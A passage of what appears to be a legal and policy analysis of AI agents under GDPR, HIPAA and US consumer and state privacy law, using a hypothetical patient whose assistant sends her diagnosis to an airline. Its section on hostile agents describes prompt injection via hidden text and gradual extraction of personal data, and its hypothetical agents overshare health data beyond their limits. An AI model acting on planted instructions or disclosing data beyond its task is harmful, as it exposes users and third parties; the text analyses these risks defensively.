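Minssen and his co-authors have a stronger case when instructions are broader. Suppose the patient tells her assistant to "look after things while I recover", which does not specify a purpose in any useful sense. The assistant reads the clinic's reply, arranges physiotherapy, writes to her employer about sick leave and asks her insurer about a claim. She might welcome each step, but no one had any of them in mind when she connected her inbox, and each one sends health data to a new recipient.

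British regulators have not relaxed the principle for AI agents. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) likewise finds that agents create no new set of data protection requirements in online advertising, although they can change how organisations need to apply the existing ones.

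The regulators' answer requires someone to stop the agent where one purpose ends and another begins. The AEPD describes one method, in which an administrator fixes the main subtasks and the agents work out the details. For instance, a law firm could set the steps of a court case and leave the reasoning within each step to its agents. The patient's provider could allow her assistant to book travel but make it ask before contacting her employer. This is workable, though the agent loses some of the independence people want from it.

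In *AI Agents under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) make a point close to the mismatch argument, but about the AI Act, the EU's product safety law for AI. They conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace, and that it is those agents that have to change. That seems the better conclusion under the GDPR too. If a company cannot say what its agent uses health data for, the problem lies in the agent rather than in the purpose limitation rule.

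### The case for giving agents more context

Some of the organisations and experts the ICO consulted favour giving agents access to a wide range of information from the start, because context helps an agent learn, perform better and personalise its results. Some added that too little access to data and tools would significantly limit what agents can do. The ICO accepts that limiting access will create difficulties, but says an organisation should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future".

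The objection has some merit. An assistant that knows about the knee can pick an aisle seat and avoid a tight connection, and the patient would probably be glad of it. That is a reason to let the assistant read the diagnosis, but the airline's agent can book an aisle seat without knowing the reason. Giving an agent more context therefore rarely justifies letting it disclose more in its messages.

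However, reading personal data is still processing, and the provider has to justify it. In 2024 the CJEU held that data minimisation prevents a social network from combining all the data it obtains about a person for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. The comparison is imperfect because a personal assistant works for its user rather than for advertisers, but unlimited use of personal data would be hard to defend for an assistant as well. According to Inside Privacy's interpretation of the AEPD's guidance, keeping large amounts of data "just in case" or to optimise performance can also conflict with both principles.

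The ICO says it is unclear which measures will let agents achieve their goals while processing data appropriately. Its call for evidence on agents closed on 20 November 2026 and will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

### Controls on what an agent can read

The simplest control is to give the agent access only to what the task needs. The AEPD calls this "need to know", and the ICO compares it to the principle of least privilege that many organisations already apply to their staff. The AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a ten-point guide, recommends that private users grant access but "not blank cheques", so a user might share one folder or calendar rather than the whole account. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reports that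 the regulator also advised users against permanent authorisations.

Nannini and colleagues want developers to enforce such limits outside the language model. A login that cannot open work documents is more reliable than an instruction not to open them, because the model might not follow the instruction every time. In the patient's case, enforcing the limits this way would have kept the bid price, the client's name and the insurance number out of the message, but not the diagnosis, which arrived in a reply that the assistant needed to read.

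Narrow access takes time to set up, and the agent will sometimes fail because a document it needs is in a folder it can't open. The options also depend on the email service. If a service offers only full access or none, the AEPD advises users to consider whether the task justifies connecting it at all.

An organisation can avoid receiving personal data it doesn't need by asking a narrower question. The AEPD gives the example of an organisation that needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. Downloading the list would expose every other guest, but the organisation could instead ask the organiser whether that employee is on it. "Zero-knowledge" techniques, which prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could avoid exposing anyone.

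The assistant could have asked the clinic, "Can she fly on the 14th?", and the clinic's agent could have replied only "yes" or "no". This works only if the other agent cooperates, and here the clinic's agent volunteered the diagnosis when asked about dates. Yes-or-no questions can also be slow. If the answer is "no", the assistant has to ask about the 15th, and if it has to try many dates, asking for the earliest one would have been simpler.

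Separating memory by task limits how long a disclosure risk lasts. If the provider stores each task separately, the diagnosis cannot turn up when the patient books a hotel next spring. The AEPD illustrates the danger with a customer service agent that keeps past complaints in one shared memory, from which a later customer might extract someone else's details. The drawback of separation is that the patient would have to repeat her seat preference for each task unless the provider keeps a small shared store for such preferences. Separation by task would not have prevented the disclosure to the airline, because the clinic's reply belonged to the same task.

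### Controls on what an agent can send

A filter on outgoing messages would have had the best chance of catching the diagnosis. The AEPD suggests checking data as they pass between an agent's steps, especially before they reach a third party. The filter could use fixed patterns to recognise insurance numbers and a small language model to recognise medical details in ordinary prose.

Filters sometimes block too much and sometimes too little. A filter that blocks all health information would also block the wheelchair request, so nobody would be waiting for the patient at the airport. A more lenient filter might let through "she'll still be on crutches after the operation", which reveals the operation. The filter also has to read every message, so it becomes one more system that processes the data. Testing is needed to find out how well such filters work.

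Rigid formats are more dependable, and the AEPD recommends them for the details an agent passes to outside tools. A booking form with fields for only the five necessary items has no place for a surgeon's name. But the assistant then can't explain anything unusual, which is one reason to let agents write to each other in ordinary language.

Human approval is the remaining control, and the AEPD recommends it for irreversible actions, including sending communications and making payments. It also suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour and letting users set their own limits. An approver needs enough information, time and authority to reject what the agent proposes. A patient recovering from surgery who glances at her phone may have the authority but too little information or time. According to the AEPD's guide for users, people who accept every permission because they are tired are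 not exercising control.

A provider can't use approval to shift the blame either. The AEPD describes a temptation to hold the human supervisor responsible for design problems when something fails. It also warns against accumulating measures without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre". For this booking, a fixed form and one question about the wheelchair would be better than five overlapping, untested controls.

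### When the receiving agent is hostile

The airline's agent has been harmless so far, but an agent run by a fraudster, or by a company that wants more data than it should have, can try to draw information out of the assistant.

An agent can extract personal data by asking for a little at a time. A false hotel agent might ask whether the guest can use stairs, then whether the difficulty is temporary, and then when she expects to recover. Each question is plausible for a hotel, but together the answers reveal a recent operation. The AEPD calls this gradual loss "model leakage" and notes that each response looks safe in isolation, so a filter that checks one message at a time will miss it. The AEPD recommends looking for connections between queries and monitoring them over long periods, but this requires keeping records of the conversations, which adds to the data at risk.

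A hostile agent can also falsely claim that the user has already given full permission, that a regulation requires the information, or that the booking will lapse within a minute. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the user's agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent treats them as legitimate commands. The instructions may be invisible to a person, for example if they are written in white text on a white background.

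These methods matter for the necessity test because a request for data does not prove that the other side needs it. Even an honest airline's agent may ask for more than the booking requires, since its operator designed it to collect useful information. The provider has to decide beforehand what a booking can require, and have the assistant refuse any other request or consult the patient about it.

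### The Rule of 2

The AEPD recommends the Rule of 2 as a minimum safeguard. Under this rule, an agent may combine at most two of three properties: it processes input that nobody controls, it has access to sensitive information, and it acts automatically. The AEPD's example of a forbidden combination is an agent that receives any email, can read the user's sensitive files and sends replies automatically. Software engineers formulated the rule in 2021 for web browsers, and others, including Meta, have adapted it to agents.

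The patient's assistant has all three properties. It reads messages from strangers and from other companies' agents, it can see her health information, and it writes to airlines without asking her. The provider would have to remove one of these properties to comply.

| What the agent keeps | What the provider must restrict | For the patient's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled input and sensitive data | Actions without human supervision | She approves each message before it goes out |
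| Sensitive data and automatic action | Input without guarantees of integrity and security | It deals only with vetted companies and ignores other messages |
| Uncontrolled input and automatic action | Access to sensitive or personal data | It can compare fares but cannot book in her name |

Each version makes the assistant noticeably less useful. The second has the same weakness as an allowlist, since the assistant could still send the diagnosis to a vetted airline. The AEPD presents the Rule of 2 as a starting point focused on cybersecurity and says organisations must also consider minimisation. A provider that follows the rule has reduced the chance that someone will steal its users' data but has not shown that its assistant sends only what a booking needs.

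### What the airline may do with the data

Purpose limitation also binds the airline, which is a separate controller. It received the patient's data to sell her a ticket and carry her, and it needs to apply the Article 6(4) factors again before using that data for anything else. Counting wheelchair requests to plan staffing would probably be compatible with the original purpose, but using her request to sell her travel insurance would not. If the airline relied on her explicit consent, the EDPB expects it to seek new consent for a new purpose unless another legal basis fits better.

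Advertising raises another problem because a system can infer information the airline never recorded. The ICO says organisations need to understand which information goes into such a system and which inferences affect the advertisements.

The unnecessary items are simpler because the airline never had a legitimate purpose for the diagnosis, so no later use can be compatible with an original one. The airline should delete the diagnosis from the booking record and the log, even if it did nothing wrong in receiving it. It could also set its agent to discard medical details that it did not request.

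Regulators have addressed AI training more directly than any other form of reuse. The Irish Data Protection Commission's position on private messages does not obviously extend to a message sent to an airline, but its position on training with special category data would cover the wheelchair request. In the Digital Omnibus negotiations, the Council wants to make AI training easier, according to White.

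Leaving the diagnosis out of the message protects the patient better than attaching a term that forbids reuse. The airline may not have agreed to the term, and the provider has little means of checking whether the airline follows it. In its work on advertising, the ICO says organisations need evidence of what their suppliers do with data and should not rely on labels or contractual assurances alone.

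### When the GDPR requires an impact assessment

A company should make most of these decisions before it launches an agent, and Article 35 of the GDPR sometimes requires it to do so in writing. A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly if it uses new technology. Some kinds of processing always require an assessment, including large-scale processing of special category data and extensive automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

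Using an agent does not automatically require a data protection impact assessment. The AEPD says that agents are undoubtedly a new technology, but that the need for an assessment depends on the processing and the type of agent, so one agent might need an assessment for some of its tasks and not for others. An organisation that assessed a process before introducing an agent should review that assessment. Guidelines endorsed by the EDPB list nine signs of high risk, such as sensitive data, combined datasets and innovative technology, and processing that shows two of them usually requires an assessment.

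On that basis, the assistant's provider needs an assessment because it searches many users' inboxes, which inevitably contain health data, and uses new technology to combine email, calendars and files. A large clinic that uses an agent to answer questions about patients also needs one, although recital 91 says that an individual doctor's patient records should not count as large-scale processing. The airline may not need one if its agent only sells seats, but it probably does if the agent handles thousands of assistance requests. The patient does not need one if she is exempt as a private user.

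The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains despite those measures, the controller must consult the regulator before processing begins. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin their compliance work by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

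That inventory has to include people who never installed the assistant. A provider that considered only its users might conclude that they had accepted the risk, and overlook the sister. The inventory should also record that the assistant can write free text to any company it finds, because most of the unnecessary items reached the airline that way.

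## Health information under HIPAA and outside it

European data protection law still applies when personal data passes from one company to another, whereas HIPAA applies only to particular organisations. In the Boston version of the patient's case, a reviewer therefore has to establish who ran each agent before asking what it should have sent.

### Who runs the agent, and for whom

Anything the clinic's agent sends is a disclosure by the clinic. A software company that runs the agent for the clinic is a business associate, and so is the company that hosts the agent's language model, because the definition includes subcontractors. HHS took a similar view in 2016 of cloud storage companies, which it considers business associates even if they store only encrypted records and have no key. A model host has a weaker argument for exemption because it has to process the text of each message.

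The patient's assistant is outside HIPAA because she chose it herself, but some arrangements are harder to classify. In its 2016 guidance on health apps, HHS explained that an app's developer becomes a business associate if it contracts with a doctor to manage patients' data, but not if the doctor only recommends the app and the patient downloads it for her own use. A reviewer assessing an assistant would look for a contract between the clinic and the assistant's provider, and for work the assistant does on the clinic's behalf, such as collecting symptoms before an appointment.

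HIPAA can cover one of a company's products and not another if the company sells one to hospitals and the other to the public. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) makes this point about technology companies generally. To determine whether HIPAA applied, the reviewer needs to know which of the company's services carried the message.

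### When a vendor's mistake is also the clinic's

The clinic needs a written contract with each business associate before that associate's agent handles any patient data. The contract must set out the permitted uses and disclosures and require safeguards. The business associate must also report any disclosure the contract does not allow and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions.

An agent that finds services at run time can break HIPAA's rule on business associate contracts as easily as the GDPR's rule on processor contracts. An online translation service becomes a business associate when it translates a medical letter, so using it without a contract is a violation even if no data leaks. In 2016 Raleigh Orthopaedic, a clinic in North Carolina, paid $750,000 to settle HHS's allegation that it had given a vendor X-rays and other data on 17,300 patients without such a contract.

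Business associates have been directly liable for their own unlawful disclosures since 2013. The clinic may also be liable, because 45 CFR 160.402(c) makes a covered entity liable for violations by its agents, including business associates, when they act within the scope of the agency. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or company that acts for another and under its control. The company that runs the software may be an agent in this sense, but the software itself is not.

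When HHS adopted the current rule in 2013, it explained that the test depends mainly on whether the clinic has the right to control how the business associate does its work, for instance by giving instructions along the way. If the clinic can only amend the contract or sue, the business associate is probably independent. The right counts even if the clinic has never used it, and the contract's label for the relationship is not decisive.

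Under this test, a clinic that supervises its AI agent well is more likely to be liable for the vendor's mistakes, because being able to rewrite the agent's instructions, approve its recipients and pause it at any moment gives the clinic a good deal of control. A clinic could object that changing a product's settings is not the same as directing the company that sells it. That argument is reasonable for a standard product with a few options, but weaker if the vendor's engineers adjust the agent whenever the clinic asks. Giving up supervision would still be a poor way to avoid liability, because the clinic would keep its own duties and be less able to meet them.

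HHS reads the scope of the agency broadly, to include careless work, mistakes and even disregard of a specific instruction, provided the business associate was doing the work the clinic had assigned. In the earlier example, the clinic allowed its AI agent to write only to physiotherapists, but the AI agent sent the diagnosis to a comparison website. If the vendor is the clinic's common-law agent, the clinic is probably liable. It would probably not be liable if the vendor had used the diagnosis solely for its own benefit, such as to develop another product.

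### The minimum necessary rule

Under 45 CFR 164.502(b), a covered entity or business associate must make reasonable efforts to limit the protected health information it uses internally, discloses or requests to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The rule resembles the GDPR's data minimisation principle, but it has large exceptions.

Under § 164.514(d), a clinic may handle routine and recurring disclosures with a standard protocol that sets what staff may send. For other disclosures, it must develop criteria and review each request against them. It may not disclose an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify the need for all of it.

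Agents are well suited to routine disclosures. A clinic can decide once that an appointment confirmation contains a name, a time and a place, and build a template with only those fields. Free text is harder because an agent that answers any question in its own words produces replies that no protocol covers, so each one needs individual review.

The regulation does not require a human to carry out the review. A clinic could use a second language model to check each reply against written criteria and log the result. Whether this counts as reasonable efforts would depend on how reliably the second model catches unnecessary details, and a clinic that had never tested it would have little evidence to show a regulator. It would be safer to let the agent answer routine questions on its own and pass the others to staff.

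The rule has six exceptions, of which three matter most here:

- disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment, and a provider's requests for that purpose
- disclosures to the patient herself
- uses and disclosures that the patient has authorised in a signed document

The others cover disclosures to HHS, disclosures that other laws require, and whatever is necessary to comply with HIPAA's own regulations.

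The treatment exception does not extend to internal uses, so the clinic has to limit what its own agent can read, even when the agent is arranging treatment. The regulation requires the clinic to identify which employees need access to which categories of information, and the clinic can do the same for its agents. An agent that books physiotherapy needs the referral and the patient's availability, but not her psychiatric history.

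### Relying on a request that software wrote

A clinic may rely on another covered entity's request as the minimum necessary, instead of working out the minimum itself, "if such reliance is reasonable under the circumstances", because the requester must also limit what it asks for. HHS extends this to requests from another covered entity's business associate, whose contract must impose the same limit. The same rule therefore applies whether an insurer or its software vendor operates the agent that sent the request.

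It may matter that no person wrote the request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026), HHS issued the rule in December 2000 and modified it in August 2002. At that time, an insurer's request came from an employee, or at least from a form an employee had designed. When a language model writes the request, perhaps nobody at the insurer has decided that the insurer needs the surgeon's notes.

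The text still supports reliance, because the rule depends on who made the request, not how, and an insurer is as responsible for its software's requests as for a clerk's. If the request was excessive, the insurer has broken the rule too. But reliance must be reasonable under the circumstances, including what the clinic knows about the sender. If the insurer has published a fixed list of documents for each type of claim and its agent requests those, the clinic can reasonably rely on the request. If the agent requests ten years of records in free text to approve a knee brace, the clinic should question it, just as it should if a clerk had asked.

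The clinic must also verify the identity and authority of a requester it does not know. Otherwise a fraudster's agent could claim to represent an insurer and get whatever information it requested. The clinic can also decline to rely on a request and make its own judgement, because the provision permits reliance but does not require it.

The provision does not cover the patient's assistant, because the assistant's provider is not a covered entity. The clinic therefore cannot justify a reply solely on the grounds that the assistant requested the information. The clinic needs one of the exceptions or its own assessment of the minimum necessary disclosure.

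### Three messages from the clinic's agent

Suppose the clinic's agent sends the patient's diagnosis, surgery date and surgeon's name to three recipients: a physiotherapist, her insurer and her assistant.

| Recipient | Why HIPAA permits the message | Does the minimum necessary rule apply? | May the agent include the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapist | Treatment | No | Yes |
| Insurer | Payment | Yes | Yes, if the insurer needs it for the claim |
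| Patient's assistant | Her authorisation | No | Yes, if the authorisation covers it |

The physiotherapist's case is the simplest. HIPAA lets the clinic disclose a patient's information to another provider for her treatment without asking her, and the minimum necessary rule does not apply. Lawmakers were concerned that a clinician might otherwise miss something important. The agent still has to make sure that the recipient is a healthcare provider, which rules out the comparison website, and that the information is for treatment. Psychotherapy notes, which a therapist keeps separately from the main record, generally need the patient's authorisation even for treatment.

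The clinic discloses information to the insurer to get paid for the operation, so the minimum necessary rule applies. If the clinic submits an electronic claim in the standard format, the mandatory fields are exempt because HIPAA requires them. The rule does apply to optional fields and to anything the agent adds in a covering message. The insurer doesn't need to know that the patient will recover at her sister's, even if the clinic's notes mention it. The agent also needs access to any restrictions the patient has requested. If she paid for an item of care in full herself, she can generally require the clinic not to tell her insurer about it for payment purposes.

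Whether the message to the assistant is permitted depends on what the patient signed. A HIPAA authorisation must describe the information, identify who may disclose and receive it, and state the purpose and an expiry date or event. It must also tell her that she can revoke it and that the recipient may pass the information on. The signature can be electronic, but it must come from her or from a personal representative with legal authority to act for her. An authorisation that the assistant completed and signed on its own would be hard to defend.

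If the patient validly authorised the Boston clinic to share her records, it was allowed to send the diagnosis, even though the assistant had asked only when she could fly. The minimum necessary rule would not apply, so the reply probably complied with HIPAA. It would breach the rules only if the authorisation was too narrow to include the diagnosis, for example if it covered just the dates on which she was fit to travel. In the Madrid version, the clinic would have to justify each item it sent.

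### The November 2026 changes to patient access

HHS announced a substantial revision of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on 16 November 2026. The rule appeared in the Federal Register three days later and takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from GAO, the federal audit office. Covered entities then have another 180 days to comply, and longer to change some existing business associate contracts (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Gayed's investor newsletter, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (2026), gives the compliance date as 19 July 2027. The existing rule therefore governs messages that agents send now.

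The revision mainly strengthens patients' access to their own records. A clinic will have to answer a request as soon as practicable and within 15 calendar days, half the current limit. It may extend the deadline once, by up to 30 days, if it explains the delay in writing. Patients will be able to view or download electronic records for free through a portal or a personal health app. Gayed adds that clinics may not use identity checks that impede access when a less burdensome check is practicable.

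Agents will benefit most from how the new rule treats apps. Until now, a patient who wanted her records in a company's app could direct the clinic to send them to the company as a third party. A federal court limited that right in 2020 to electronic copies of electronic health records. Under the new rule, her own right of access includes receiving her information through a personal health app, if the clinic can readily produce it in that form. Kristen Valdes, whose company b.well Connected Health supplies health data technology, called this a "first party request", according to Health Data Management.

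If sending records to the app counts as giving them to the patient, the minimum necessary rule does not apply and she does not have to give a separate authorisation. The clinic also has less reason to ask what the app will do with the records.

It is less clear whether a general-purpose assistant counts as a personal health app. Pennic describes the new category as consumer-directed apps that no covered entity or business associate manages. HHS's proposed 2021 definition also required that the information be managed, shared and controlled primarily for the individual, not the app's developer. An assistant that fetches test results for its user would seem to qualify, but under a definition like HHS's, it would have a weaker case if its provider also trained models on those results.

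The revision also permits more disclosures without the patient's authorisation. Gayed reports that a new provision, § 164.506(c)(6), covers disclosures to social services agencies, community organisations and home-based care providers to coordinate an individual's care. The clinic's agent could use it to arrange help at home after the operation. Many of these organisations are not covered entities, so HIPAA would no longer protect the information once they had it. Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, reports that Paula Stannard, the director of HHS's Office for Civil Rights, is "convinced" that the revision will improve data sharing and care coordination.

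The 2021 proposal would also have added an exception to the minimum necessary rule, which the law firm Fenwick described as an exception for care coordination. HHS's draft limited it to individual-level care coordination and case management, and only when the recipient or requester was a health plan or a covered provider. A clinic should check the amended § 164.502(b) before it programs such an exception into its agent. The proposed exception would have made little difference to the three messages above, because the physiotherapist's was already exempt, the insurer's concerned payment, and the assistant's provider is neither a health plan nor a healthcare provider.

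Changes to HIPAA's separate Security Rule are further away. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that HHS has moved its target date to July 2027 and expects it to adopt only the less controversial proposals. One of those proposals would require organisations to keep a map of how electronic health information moves through their systems. Such a map would give a clinic much of the information a reviewer needs to trace an agent's disclosure.

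### The rules against information blocking

The minimum necessary rule discourages clinics from sending too much information, but another federal law, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, prohibits information blocking. This means interfering with access to electronic health information, or with its exchange or use, unless the law requires it or a recognised exception applies. The prohibition covers healthcare providers, developers of certified health software and health information networks. Developers and networks face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Providers can lose part of their Medicare payments, but only if they knew their conduct was unreasonable.

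The conflict between the two laws is limited, because a practice that the law requires is not information blocking. When the clinic withholds irrelevant notes from the insurer, it is following the minimum necessary rule. That rule does not apply to records that the patient asked the clinic to send to her assistant, so the clinic cannot use it to justify withholding them.

The clinic also cannot refuse merely because it distrusts the assistant. HHS has said that a covered entity may not deny a patient's request to send her records to an app merely because of concerns about how the app will use them. The clinic may warn her, provided the warning is accurate and unbiased. It may also protect its own systems, for example by rejecting an app that cannot authenticate itself, but a security exception must be based on a real and specific risk to the records it holds.

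Even so, the clinic's agent did not need to volunteer the diagnosis, because a date would have answered the assistant's question. Not sending information that nobody has requested does not interfere with anyone's access. The clinic could therefore set its agent to answer only the question asked, and to supply more when the patient or her assistant requests it. That would have kept the diagnosis from the airline without exposing the clinic to a complaint.

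The law is less settled on whether a clinic can refuse an agent because it is an agent. In December 2025 ONC, the HHS office responsible for health technology, proposed a set of changes called HTI-5. One would have clarified that the definitions of "access" and "use" include automated means, such as autonomous AI systems. A clinic or software company that admitted human users but blocked their agents would then have found it harder to argue that it was not interfering with access.

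ONC's October 2026 final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, does not decide this. It amends Parts 170 and 172 of the health regulations, which cover software certification and a national exchange framework, while the information blocking definitions are in Part 171. ONC expects its changes to allow new AI systems that combine FHIR, the main standard for exchanging health records, with newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects language models to outside data.

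The current definitions may already support a good argument for giving patients' agents access. "Access" means the ability or means necessary to make the information available for exchange or use, and "use" means the ability to understand it and act on it. Neither definition mentions a human. A patient who cannot manage several hospital portals by herself may depend on software to do it, so excluding the software would in practice exclude her. A clinic may, however, have trouble telling a patient's agent from an impostor, and repeated requests from thousands of agents could overload its systems. These problems justify authenticating agents and limiting their traffic, and the existing exceptions leave some room for both, but they do not justify a general ban.

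### When a disclosure is a breach, and what it costs

If the clinic's agent does send something it should not have, the clinic must decide whether the disclosure was a breach. HIPAA presumes that any use or disclosure the Privacy Rule does not permit is a breach, unless the clinic can show a low probability that someone has compromised the information. The presumption covers only "unsecured" information, which excludes properly encrypted data. The risk assessment must consider at least four factors:

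1. the nature and extent of the information, including how easily it identifies someone
2. who used it or received it
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
4. how far the clinic has reduced the risk

The diagnosis reached the comparison website with the patient's name attached, and the website has no duty of confidentiality under HIPAA. Even if no human read the message, that would not help the clinic much, because the third factor covers acquiring information as well as viewing it, and the website's system stored the text. The clinic's best hope is the fourth factor. If the website quickly and reliably confirms that it has deleted every copy, including those in its logs and with its model host, the clinic might be able to show a low probability of compromise. The outcome would be different if the agent had sent the diagnosis to the wrong physiotherapist, who has professional and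 legal duties to keep it confidential.

Sending too much data to the right recipient can also be a breach. HHS has confirmed that violations of the minimum necessary rule need the same risk assessment. If the agent sends the insurer ten years of records for one claim, the second factor, who received the data, favours the clinic because the insurer must also comply with HIPAA.

After a breach, the clinic must notify the patient without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. It must also notify HHS, within the same period if the breach affects 500 or more people and in an annual report if it affects fewer. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the clinic must also notify prominent media there. A business associate must notify the clinic within 60 days at most. If the business associate is the clinic's common-law agent, however, the clinic's own 60 days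 start when the business associate discovers the breach or should have discovered it. A clinic that closely controls its business associate therefore needs a contract that requires notice within days.

HHS sets penalties in tiers according to how blameworthy the organisation was. The amounts below reflect its January 2026 inflation adjustment. The regulation caps penalties for identical violations at $2,190,294 a year in every tier, but since 2019 HHS has applied lower caps to the first three.

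| What the organisation knew or did | Penalty per violation | Annual cap HHS applies |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not reasonably have known | $145 to $73,011 | About $36,500 |
| Had reasonable cause, without wilful neglect | $1,461 to $73,011 | About $146,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 to $73,011 | About $365,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected in that time | $73,011 to $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

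An agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. If a faulty template adds a diagnosis to every appointment confirmation, HHS could count a violation for each patient. The clinic has a defence if it did not act with wilful neglect and corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. This gives clinics a strong reason to check their agents' messages regularly. Wilful neglect includes reckless indifference, so a clinic that sees its agent overshare in tests and deploys it anyway risks the higher penalty tiers.

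The patient has no right to any of this money, and HIPAA does not let her sue. She can complain to HHS, and her state's attorney general can sue on behalf of the state's residents.

### The assistant's duties under federal consumer law

None of these HIPAA duties apply to the assistant's provider when the assistant passes the diagnosis to the airline. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can respond to that disclosure in two ways.

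The Health Breach Notification Rule covers companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records. These are electronic records of identifiable health information that can draw on several sources and are managed, shared and controlled by or primarily for the individual. The company must notify the people affected and the FTC after a breach of security. A breach need not involve a hacker, and since a 2024 amendment the definition has expressly included unauthorised disclosures by the company itself.

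The FTC had already applied the rule in that way in a case where no one had broken into the company's systems. In 2023 GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC alleged that it had shared users' health information with Facebook, Google and others without authorisation and had not notified those users.

The assistant fits parts of the definition well. It draws health information from the patient's clinic, email and files, and holds it for her. But the FTC has said that a service must relate to health more than tangentially, and a tool that books flights and sorts email might not. A provider that advertises a connection to its users' medical records will find it hard to argue that its service relates to health only tangentially. If the rule applies, the provider would have to argue that the patient authorised the disclosure by asking for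 a flight. She authorised the wheelchair request, but it is hard to see how she authorised disclosing her diagnosis. If the argument failed, the provider would owe her a notice within 60 days, and could face a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation for not sending it.

The FTC can also act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Section 5 is not limited to health data, so it can also protect the sister's phone number. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. If the provider advertised that its assistant "shares only what each booking needs", the message to the airline is evidence that the claim was false. In a similar case, the online counselling service BetterHelp agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million over FTC allegations that it had promised to keep health data private and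 then shared it for advertising.

A provider that promised nothing could still be acting unfairly. The FTC would have to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The patient could not have avoided the disclosure because she never saw the message. Substantial injury is harder to show from one airline booking, but small harms to many people can together count as substantial injury. The case would be much stronger if the provider knew that its assistant regularly disclosed diagnoses.

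GoodRx and BetterHelp both shared data deliberately, for advertising. Sharing too much data through an assistant's mistake is less blameworthy, and neither settlement shows how the FTC would treat it. Section 5 also has a practical weakness, because the FTC usually cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first violation.

The FTC cannot use Section 5 against the airline because the FTC Act exempts air carriers. The Department of Transportation polices their unfair and deceptive practices under a separate statute. A reviewer of the Boston booking would therefore deal with one regulator for the clinic, another for the assistant and a third for the airline.

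### Washington's health data law

Some states protect health data that HIPAA does not cover. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers information that a company infers from other data, so an airline ticket with a wheelchair request and a surgeon's name could reveal health data even without the diagnosis.

A company may share this data only with the person's consent, or to the extent necessary to provide a product or service the person has requested from it, which is close to a purpose test. The wheelchair request meets that test because the patient asked for it. The diagnosis, surgery date and surgeon's name were not necessary to fulfill the request, so the provider would have needed her consent to share them, separate from any consent to collect them. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

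The law's exception for necessary data applies only when the person the data concerns requested the service. If the sister's email mentions that she is pregnant, the patient's request for a flight does not let the provider collect that fact without the sister's consent. Read literally, the law creates the same problem for assistants that read inboxes as Article 9 of the GDPR does.

The law might cover the Boston patient even though she lives outside Washington. It protects Washington residents and anyone whose health data a company collects in Washington, and it defines collecting to include receiving, accessing and otherwise processing data. If the assistant's provider or its model host processes her messages in Seattle, she can argue that the law covers her. A court might well find that result too broad, since it would make one state's law apply to much of the country's cloud computing.

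Unlike HIPAA, the Washington law lets individuals sue, through the state's consumer protection act. They have to prove an injury to their business or property, and embarrassment about a diagnosis would not count.

### Service providers and third parties in California

California's consumer privacy law would apply if the patient lived there and the provider was large enough to be covered. The law distinguishes between service providers and third parties. A service provider processes personal information for a business under a written contract that forbids it to sell the information or use it for its own unrelated purposes. A third party is, broadly, any other recipient. The distinction resembles the GDPR's distinction between a processor and a separate controller, but under California law a company that works entirely on another's instructions is not a service provider without the required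 contract.

The need for a contract matters when agents find each other at run time. The provider's model host can be a service provider, because the two companies have had time to sign a contract. A translation service that the assistant discovers mid-task cannot be one unless it accepts suitable terms before receiving the data. Otherwise it is a third party and may use the data more freely.

The airline is a third party because it uses the booking data for its own business. The provider does not "sell" the data if it receives nothing of value for it, or if the patient directed the disclosure. The patient directed the provider to send her name and dates, but not her diagnosis. If the airline pays the provider a commission, the provider could therefore face the argument that it sold her health information. The provider could reply that the airline pays for bookings, not diagnoses, which seems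 the better view when the airline had no use for the diagnosis.

Another California provision fits the facts more closely. It requires a business to collect, use and share personal information only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another compatible purpose that it has disclosed. Regulations tie this test to the consumer's reasonable expectations. In 2025 the state's attorney general relied on the provision against Healthline, a health information website that had given advertisers the titles of articles people were reading, some of which suggested a diagnosis. Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million. A user whose AI assistant gave an airline her surgeon's name would be at least as surprised as Healthline's readers.

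The patient could not sue over this under the California law, which allows private claims mainly for certain data breaches caused by poor security. Massachusetts's consumer protection statute, chapter 93A, would give her a more general option because it lets individuals sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, though she would have to show that the disclosure injured her.

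## Trade secrets carried in the same message

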